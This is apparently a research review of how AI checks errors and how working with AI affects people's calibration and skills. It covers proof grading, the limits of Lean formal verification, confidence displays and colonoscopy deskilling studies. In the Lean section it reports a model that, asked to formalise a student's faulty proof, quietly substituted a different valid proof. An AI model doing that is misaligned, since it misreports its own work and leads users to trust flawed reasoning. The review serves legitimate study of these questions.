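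Grading also involves judging how serious an error is, so low agreement doesn't always mean that a model missed something. But Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scored proofs about 1.4 points too high on average, out of a possible seven, as a grader who overlooked errors would. The test did not include the newest models. Its problems were already public, so it may overstate how well the tested models would do on unfamiliar proofs.

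A model's instructions also affect how well it finds errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) found that models consistently failed to locate subtle errors when asked to judge a whole research-level proof at once, and did better when they had to justify each step separately.

The evidence on scientific papers comes from older models. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors into machine learning papers chosen to be newer than most of the tested models' training data, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors", which is so many that their warnings would be almost useless to an author.

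### What a formal proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program at its core checks every step against fixed logical rules. Unlike an AI check, it applies the same rules to a new argument as to a famous one, so familiarity doesn't affect the result. A proof that Lean cannot verify stays unverified, whereas an error that an AI overlooks looks the same as a correct answer.

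Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as someone has written it in Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible translation leaves out the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

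Most people would also need an AI to translate their argument into Lean, and the AI may correct the argument without telling them. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model wrote a different, valid one. Lean accepted it, but a student who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof could have concluded that her own was correct.

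The same gap appears in research. There is a Lean version of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found that one supporting estimate is stronger in the written paper than in Lean. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but readers still have to check the written argument themselves.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that translates students' proofs into Lean and then shows each student, in ordinary language, how it interpreted every step, so that the student can notice if it checked something she didn't write. No comparable tool exists for a diagnosis or an essay, because nobody can state in Lean what would make one correct.

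### Making a check more independent

The simplest way to stop an AI from following a person's answer is to withhold that answer. Telling the AI to ignore it is less reliable, as the physicians' trial showed. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that two older models were still biased when told to ignore which side of a dispute the user was on. Users can't count on prompts that ask the AI to think differently, either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tried several on forecasting questions, and with nearly all of them the model's errors still tended to coincide with people's.

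The person should not see the AI's answer first either. In Shi's study, raters working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. The study did not establish that the assistance caused the difference. Still, it is probably safest for the clinician and the AI to diagnose the case separately and for the software to compare their answers afterwards.

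An AI has to read a proof or an essay to check it, but it can work out its own solution first. Ospanov's team found that models graded better on average when they had a correct solution to compare with, although some smaller models did worse. The AI's own solution may be wrong, however. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and then tried again without seeing their first answers. They repeated the original error 79% of the time and corrected only 8% of the wrong answers. An AI's errors should overlap less with a person's than with its own earlier ones, but withholding the person's answer cannot remove a blind spot they share.

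When the AI has to see the person's reasoning, it helps if the person says they are unsure. When Lopez's team added a statement that the clinician was not confident, three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to flawed reasoning, while still benefiting from good reasoning. If the clinician and the AI then disagree, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser recommend sending the case to a second clinician who can judge it independently.

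## Whether people know how accurate they are with AI

A clinician who feels sure of a diagnosis is unlikely to recheck it, so her calibration (the match between her confidence and her accuracy) affects which errors she finds. Someone who says she is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Studies of people working with AI measure three kinds of confidence, and someone can judge one accurately and another badly. People's confidence in the AI is their estimate of how often its answers are right, and it affects how much the lack of a warning reassures them. Their confidence in themselves is their estimate of how well they would do alone, and it affects how carefully they search and whether they heed a warning. Their confidence in the joint answer, reached with the AI's help, affects whether they look again afterwards.

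### How good average calibration can mislead

In an earlier example, errors remained in 2% of inputs familiar to the AI and 30% of unfamiliar ones if the person did not search. Suppose a clinician handles 1,000 such inputs without searching and is 96.6% confident every time:

| Inputs | Answers right | Her confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the AI (950) | 931 (98%) | 96.6% | Underconfident by 1.4 points |
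| Unfamiliar to the AI (50) | 35 (70%) | 96.6% | Overconfident by 26.6 points |
| All (1,000) | 966 (96.6%) | 96.6% | None |

Her estimates are perfectly calibrated on average, but she puts the chance of an error at 3.4% every time. That is below the 4.5% that made a full search worthwhile in that example, so she never searches, even when the chance is really 30%.

A common measure, expected calibration error, would not reveal the problem. It groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. All her answers fall into one group, where the gap is zero.

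*Discrimination* measures whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Researchers often score it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The clinician's score would be 0.5, because she is equally confident in all her answers.

### What people think language models know

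In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied people's confidence in an AI's answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from one of three older language models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants could not see.

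The models' internal confidence had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people. This internal confidence could therefore help identify answers that were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations did not convey it. People's calibration error with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

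The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. People used to more reliable answers would overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions. Today's models would get more of them right, which would probably reduce the overestimate, but people might be no better at telling which answers were wrong.

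A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

These phrases influenced people. When Steyvers and his co-authors looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination were both better. But their own answers were no more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to correct a wrong answer. A clinician who suspects an error may be better able to correct it, since she can examine the patient again or ask a colleague.

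### Higher scores and similar overconfidence

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 reasoning problems from a law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated their own score, ChatGPT's score without them, and the score they would have got without ChatGPT:

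| Score out of 20 | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant alone | 11.6 | 9.5 (different people, in an earlier study) |

People overestimated all three. The estimate for ChatGPT alone is rough because the spread of answers implies that some people gave scores above the maximum of 20.

Compared with the earlier study, people using ChatGPT seemed to have about twice the bias in judging their own performance. But the second experiment, which had its own comparison group, did not confirm this. It included 452 people, and the researchers offered a bonus for accurate estimates:

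| | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score out of 20 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they were no more overconfident overall. Discrimination was almost identical, at 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that AI makes people worse at judging their own performance.

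People with ChatGPT made fewer mistakes, but they were about ten points more confident in the mistakes they made. This suggests a problem for error detection, because people who recheck only what they doubt would recheck fewer of these errors.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. About a fifth of participants in the first experiment said they had used ChatGPT to verify answers they had worked out themselves. These participants did not seem to judge their scores any better.

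Overconfidence is also common without AI. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult and tried them out on 90 students, who were 64% confident on average but got only 47% right. By contrast, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by 0.9 questions in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group with ordinary AI help. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may depend more on the test than on the AI.

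Neither Steyvers et al. nor Fernandes et al. reported calibration separately for inputs unfamiliar to the AI. Fernandes et al. note that their test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, so their results may mostly describe familiar inputs.

### More confident after a wrong answer

An AI's answer can make people more confident even when the answer is wrong. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles alone and then again with an AI's help. Their confidence rose whether or not the AI's classification matched the reference label. Reading the articles a second time may have caused part of the rise. People can also reasonably disagree about how to classify news, so a mismatch with the label may not mean the AI was wrong.

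*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an answer from that of its explanation. People answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation:

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence rating | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy, which fits the finding that longer explanations are more convincing but no more informative.

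In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but by at most about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. They would struggle to use such a small difference to find their mistakes.

### Whether showing the AI's confidence helps

Software could display an AI's confidence to help people tell when it is likely to be wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people, who judged whether 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI predicted 32 of the 40 correctly. People who saw both its predictions and its confidence in each one got 82.5% right, compared with 79% for those who saw only the predictions and 78% for those without AI.

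The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was suitably low on four and too high on the other four. People who saw the confidence figures were less likely to follow the AI on the low-confidence errors and more likely to follow it on the high-confidence ones. Showing confidence therefore helps when an AI has low confidence in its wrong answers, but it could do harm on unfamiliar inputs if the AI has high confidence in most of its wrong answers there.

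Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found a similar pattern in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, which compared three AI systems of different quality. The 135 participants identified objects in distorted images, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Displaying the AI's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate system, lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, and made no clear difference with the third.

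The researchers suspect that the worst system's confidence was also the least trustworthy. An AI that behaves like the best system on familiar inputs might behave like the worst one on unfamiliar inputs. The confidence figures may not be the only cause of the effect, because the version that displayed them also showed several possible answers instead of one.

An AI's confidence may not improve people's decisions even when it is accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but did no better overall because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low. In another experiment, cautious wording made people accept fewer of the AI's answers but did not improve people's accuracy.

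People can also rely on a display of uncertainty instead of checking the answer themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them detect errors. Marking it on the relationships stated in an answer made people follow fewer links and search the web less.

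#### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating the confidence of advice made people's final answers more accurate on nearly all the tasks tested. Participants answered questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm or incomes, then saw the advice and could revise their answers. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, which the researchers used as a stand-in for an AI.

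Exaggerating the AI's confidence worked because the advice was usually right and people gave it too little weight, as they did in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. On inputs where an AI is usually wrong, the same exaggeration would lead people to give up correct answers. The participants also had no feedback, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and his co-authors say the method is not suitable for practical use.

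#### Learning to correct for an AI's confidence

People can learn to adjust for an overconfident AI if they find out each time whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026, *Learning to Trust*) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was correct, using only its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, people's judgements improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. Of the people given an AI that was more confident when it was wrong, 44% failed to learn this.

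Each participant dealt with only one calibration pattern. If an AI is well calibrated on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, its users have to learn both patterns and recognise which one applies.

An AI check may have an advantage here because it assesses the person's answer instead of its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it came from the model than when it came from the user. Some wrong answers received close to zero confidence when they came from the user but up to 60% when they came from the model. A model may therefore judge a clinician's diagnosis more critically than its own, although a clinician's reasoning can also mislead models.

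### Choosing what to check again

People with little time might recheck only the answers they feel least sure about. Suppose a third of someone's answers are wrong and she rechecks the fifth in which she is least confident. With a discrimination score of 0.62, as in the experiments with ChatGPT, she would recheck about 28% of her errors, compared with 20% if she chose answers at random. If she instead used a signal with a score of 0.75, similar to the language models' internal confidence, she would recheck about 39%. (These figures assume that confidence in right answers and in wrong ones follows two bell curves of equal width.)

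Overconfidence in oneself and in the AI can also combine. Suppose a clinician is 83% sure of a diagnosis that is wrong. She still sees a 17% chance of error, and searching for one is worth her time whenever that chance is above 4.5%. She then runs an AI check that never raises false alarms, and it gives no warning. If she believes the check misses 10% of errors, she lowers her estimate to 2% and stops searching. But if it really misses 60%, her estimate should be about 11%, and she should keep looking.

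If the check does give a warning, a clinician's confidence may stop her from acting on it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with the person's answer. This reluctance protects correct answers from false alarms. But a clinician is least likely to notice the errors she feels surest about, and she may also be least willing to let an AI correct them.

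## Whether people's unaided ability declines after working with AI

The calculations so far have mostly treated *m*, a person's miss rate when working alone, as fixed, but working with AI may raise it.

People can do worse when they no longer have an AI's help for several reasons. They may make less effort for a short time, perhaps less than an hour. They may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. Or they may have lost a skill they once had, which is called deskilling. Randomised experiments have found slightly worse performance just after people used AI, and that students can learn less when an AI supplies the answers. The evidence that experienced people lose a skill is weaker and comes mainly from studies of colonoscopy, which disagree.

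### Colonoscopy in Poland and Yokohama

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the live video as the doctor searches. Hospitals often judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Over the next three months or so, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed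 without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Yokohama hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Of the 4,712 matched patients analysed, half had a colonoscopy without AI. Adenoma detection in those procedures did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the installation seemed to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

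An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That may be too generous, because doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and the improvement could hide a loss of skill from using AI. All the doctors in the study had access to AI, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. The editorial also notes that the study covered one hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

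### Other explanations for the Polish fall

The Polish study compared patients seen mostly in autumn with patients seen mostly in winter, and the two periods differed in other ways too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, although some of the extra procedures replaced screening work that had stopped. Patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas than the earlier patients.

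Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and the estimated effect hardly changed. But they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and did not know why 37% of the patients had needed a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the study can't show whether doctors searched less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether the later patients who had a procedure without AI were chosen at random.

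Detection was also fairly low with the AI on, when the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. If the figures are taken at face value, the AI made up for only about half of the fall in unaided detection. It would therefore look helpful compared with the doctors' current unaided rate, even though they had found adenomas in more patients before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors working without AI in those trials had used it before.

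But detection rates both with and without AI would also be lower if the winter patients had fewer adenomas. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, or by about a fifth. In Poland, the rate with AI was about an eighth higher than without it in the same months. The AI may therefore have helped roughly as much as usual, with fewer adenomas to find.

The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. It isn't obvious why AI would affect them so much more. One centre had started at 39.7%, far above the others. Without that centre, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some doctors' starting rates that autumn may have been unusually high by chance.

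The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas or cancers, which suggests that the decline was mainly in small growths, though there were too few serious cases to be sure. The detection rate would fall whether doctors saw fewer growths or left more of the harmless-looking ones alone.

The Yokohama study avoids some of these problems because patients examined with and without AI came to the same hospital in the same years, so a bad season or a change in national policy would have affected both groups. Its three years of data also reduce the influence of a single unusual winter. These differences could explain why only the Polish study found a decline, but they do not show that AI had no effect in Poland.

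A stable adenoma rate can also hide other changes. In the Yokohama data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The Yokohama researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* points out that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI should have made little difference to whether doctors saw them. The researchers think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in a way the matching missed. The dispute is about AI's effect while it is in use, but it shows that the adenoma rate may be a poor measure of how well doctors detect the lesions that matter most.

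### What happened when Norwegian clinics removed the AI

The Polish and Japanese doctors continued to use AI for some patients. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, instead tested 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp measuring five millimetres or more:

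| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because those with low rates performed few procedures in the last phase. The odds ratio, which adjusts for this, is close to 1, meaning little or no change.

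The results do not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The interval excludes the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, so a loss that large seems unlikely among these doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may have been temporary. Doctors who alternate between working with and without AI might search less actively on the days without it, then recover once it is permanently removed. If so, the Polish study found an after-effect of using AI rather than a loss of skill. This is speculative, because nobody tested the Polish doctors again after removing their AI.

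The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian doctors who had used such software. Those early in their careers relied on it more, while most of those late in their careers found its alerts distracting and stopped using it. Doctors who ignore the software have little opportunity to become dependent on it. The Polish doctors might also have resisted it, since they had almost 28 years' experience on average, but their software came on automatically.

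For the inexperienced doctors, the more important question is whether AI prevented them from learning. About 17 months passed, on average, between their first-phase and last-phase procedures, yet their unaided detection did not clearly improve. AI may have slowed their progress, or they may have already stopped improving before the study began. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have helped to show which explanation is right.

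### Solving fractions and reading without the assistant

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and seasons, but most have lasted for less than an hour. Liu and colleagues, whose work on fractions came up earlier, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants practised with GPT-5, to which the researchers had given the correct answers, and then lost it without warning after ten to fifteen minutes. Everyone then answered three final questions alone:

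| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably much too large. To leave out people who could not do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check together removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it.

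This flaw could explain the whole gap. If both groups began with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have failed the practice problems without help. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 would have averaged 75%, about the same as the people who never had AI.

The second experiment excluded people based on a test of easy fractions that everyone took before the AI was available. Similar shares of both groups dropped out of the analysis, and the gap between them shrank to six points. That gap was still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping could have been.

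Even this smaller gap does not show that people lost an ability, because those without AI had more practice. They had just solved 11 problems by hand, with corrections when they made mistakes. One of the three final problems was also an exact repeat of a practice problem, which gave people who had worked it out a few minutes earlier an advantage over those who had copied the answer.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The groups scored similarly on the three easy fraction problems, but those are a weak test of motivation.

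The reading experiment used short passages with multiple-choice questions, and all the final passages were new. Its 13-point gap is the largest of those unaffected by the exclusion flaw, but it was the smallest of the three experiments.

Some of these gaps probably arose because people were less willing to try. A skipped question counted as wrong, so skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in both the second fraction experiment and the reading experiment. Participants earned the same however well they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. That feeling might fade after a few problems or return every time the AI is unavailable. The researchers did not retest anyone later.

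A loss of this size would not necessarily cancel the benefit of an AI check. Suppose AI use raised the share of errors that a person misses alone from 23% to 29%, as in the second fraction experiment, and that having the check did not make the person search less carefully. The check would then have to correct more than about 21% of the missed errors to leave fewer than before. The hypothetical clinician from earlier sections, who acts on 70% of correct warnings, would correct 63% of the errors she had missed on inputs familiar to the AI and 28% on unfamiliar ones. Because 28% is only slightly above the required 21%, any reduction in searching could remove the benefit on unfamiliar inputs.

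### Writing an essay after adopting the AI's text

In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using AI. They randomly assigned 900 people to three groups and analysed data from 659 of them. Everyone wrote an argumentative essay, then another without AI 15 to 20 minutes later.

One group was told to let the AI write the first essay and to change as little as possible. Another group had to submit a position and an outline before it could use the AI. They then compared their points with the AI's, recorded at least one disagreement and wrote the final text in their own words. The third group never had AI. Two raters, who did not know which group a writer belonged to, scored the reasoning in each essay from 1 to 7.

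On the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than those who had never used AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59). This is a small difference, at 0.28 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random person who had adopted the AI's text would outscore a random person from the other group about 42% of the time.

People who had committed to a position first scored 0.21 points higher than the group without AI, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

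Missed practice seems to explain less of the result here than it did for the fractions. Everyone had written a short essay before the experiment began. The group without AI averaged about 3.8 on that essay and again on the final one, so practice had not visibly improved their writing. The people who adopted the AI's text started at about 4.0 and ended at about 3.5. The two essays differed in length and topic, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that these people wrote worse than they could have an hour earlier.

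The researchers did not preregister the study, which would have meant publicly committing to their analysis beforehand. They had written an internal plan but made some choices after seeing the data. They also removed 69 of the 328 people in the group without AI because their writing looked AI-generated, which nobody can judge reliably. This exclusion applied only to that group. Putting these people back left the difference at 0.38, and it never fell below 0.29 even when the researchers added back the lowest-scoring essays first.

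The study did not similarly screen the other two groups, whose members could also have secretly used AI for the final essay, raising their scores. It may therefore understate the harm from adopting AI text and overstate how well the group that committed first performed.

The group that committed first worked in much the same order as someone who uses an AI check, so its result is encouraging. But these people also had to compare arguments and rewrite their essays, and the experiment can't show which of these steps protected them. A clinician who glances at a green light does neither. The instruction to adopt the AI's text was deliberately extreme, so most ordinary use probably falls between the two conditions.

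### Failing to learn in the first place

Beginners have less skill to lose than experienced doctors, but AI could stop them from acquiring it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Liu and colleagues report that this made the students do worse later without it, and that a version designed to tutor students partly avoided the harm. They also cite an experiment by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework still did worse some time afterwards, which suggests that the harm can outlast a single session.

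Adults can miss out on learning too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those who had an AI assistant later scored lower on a test of their understanding of the library than those without one. Since none of them had used the library before, the lower scores show that they learned less, not that they lost knowledge. The study was small, but its result fits the one from high school mathematics.

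In these experiments, the AI helped people do the work. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi et al., 2024) came closer to testing an AI check. University students reviewed each other's work, and an AI examined each review and prompted the student to improve it if it seemed weak. After several weeks, the researchers removed the prompts for some students, who then wrote weaker reviews than those who kept them. A self-review checklist helped, but not as much as the AI.

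This shows that the students had not fully learned to do for themselves what the prompts had done for them, but not that their ability had declined. People usually do worse when they lose useful help, even if they are as capable as before. To detect a decline, the researchers would have needed a group that wrote reviews without prompts from the beginning.

The result is still evidence against the idea that a check automatically trains its users. Red alerts fell among the Kenyan clinicians, which suggests that they learned from the check, but they also received coaching. Warnings may teach people more when someone helps them work out why they made a mistake.

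### Ability on unfamiliar inputs

The argument that AI weakens error detection is mainly about unusual cases, but most of these studies tested people on ordinary ones. Participants had just practised the kind of fraction problems they were tested on. The reading passages and the second essay were on new topics, so the deficits extended to material people had not seen before. But the form of the task stayed the same, and neither experiment compared familiar topics with unfamiliar ones.

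Even in a new patient, most adenomas look much like ones an experienced doctor has found before, so an overall colonoscopy detection rate mainly measures skill on familiar inputs. A doctor could keep finding common polyps while getting worse at recognising a rare, flat lesion, or could become slightly slower at finding common polyps without getting worse at recognising unusual ones.

Studies of this size are too small to show which of these happens. Suppose doctors find a type of lesion in 2% of procedures, and the rate then falls to 1.6%. That is a drop of a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 17,000 procedures from before doctors started using AI and another 17,000 from afterwards. The Polish study had 795 and 648.

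## Experiments that would support or refute cognitive dependence

To test whether using AI has made people cognitively dependent, researchers have to take groups that differ only in whether they used AI and compare how well they later reason without it. Several well-known studies lack comparable groups, a later test without AI, or both.

### Surveys and brain recordings

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more reported less critical thinking. The correlation is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a different table and did not fix this discrepancy.

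The survey measured critical thinking with eight questions that asked people to rate themselves, for example on how often they reflect on their own biases, and did not test their reasoning. Four of the eight asked whether people question or cross-check information, including what AI gives them, and one of the questions about AI use asked whether they trust its recommendations. Part of the correlation between AI use and critical thinking may therefore come from asking about the same attitude twice.

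Even with a proper reasoning test, a survey like this would not establish the cause. People who use AI a lot may already differ from those who don't (selection). In Gerlich's sample, heavy users tended to be younger and less educated. Holding education constant would only reduce the correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42, so education alone doesn't explain the result, but the survey could not measure every such difference. Causation could also run the other way, if people use AI because they dislike analysing things.

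In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work for examples of how they had used it. The respondents said they had thought critically in 555 of 936 examples. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation, and that some respondents confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it.

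Lower effort is also different from lower ability. One respondent stopped second-guessing their spelling because the AI made few mistakes. Putting in less effort may be sensible in that case, but we can't tell from this whether the respondent could still find spelling mistakes without the AI.

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people who have been using AI have to work without it. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote three essays each, with one group using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, and had trouble quoting their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their connectivity rose, but not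 to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start.

In their comment on *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also object that the paper doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 positive results by chance. People in the search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as those without tools, which does not fit the idea that any outside help builds up a "cognitive debt". People who used ChatGPT may have quoted their essays badly because they hadn't written the sentences themselves, rather than because their memory had got worse.

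The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out a further problem with the fourth session in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* Participants were writing about a topic they had already covered, which may have changed the demands of the task. Connectivity also rose in people who switched *to* ChatGPT, the opposite of what Green would have expected. Kosmyna told the magazine that more connectivity is not necessarily better, because it can reflect engagement, inefficiency or overload.

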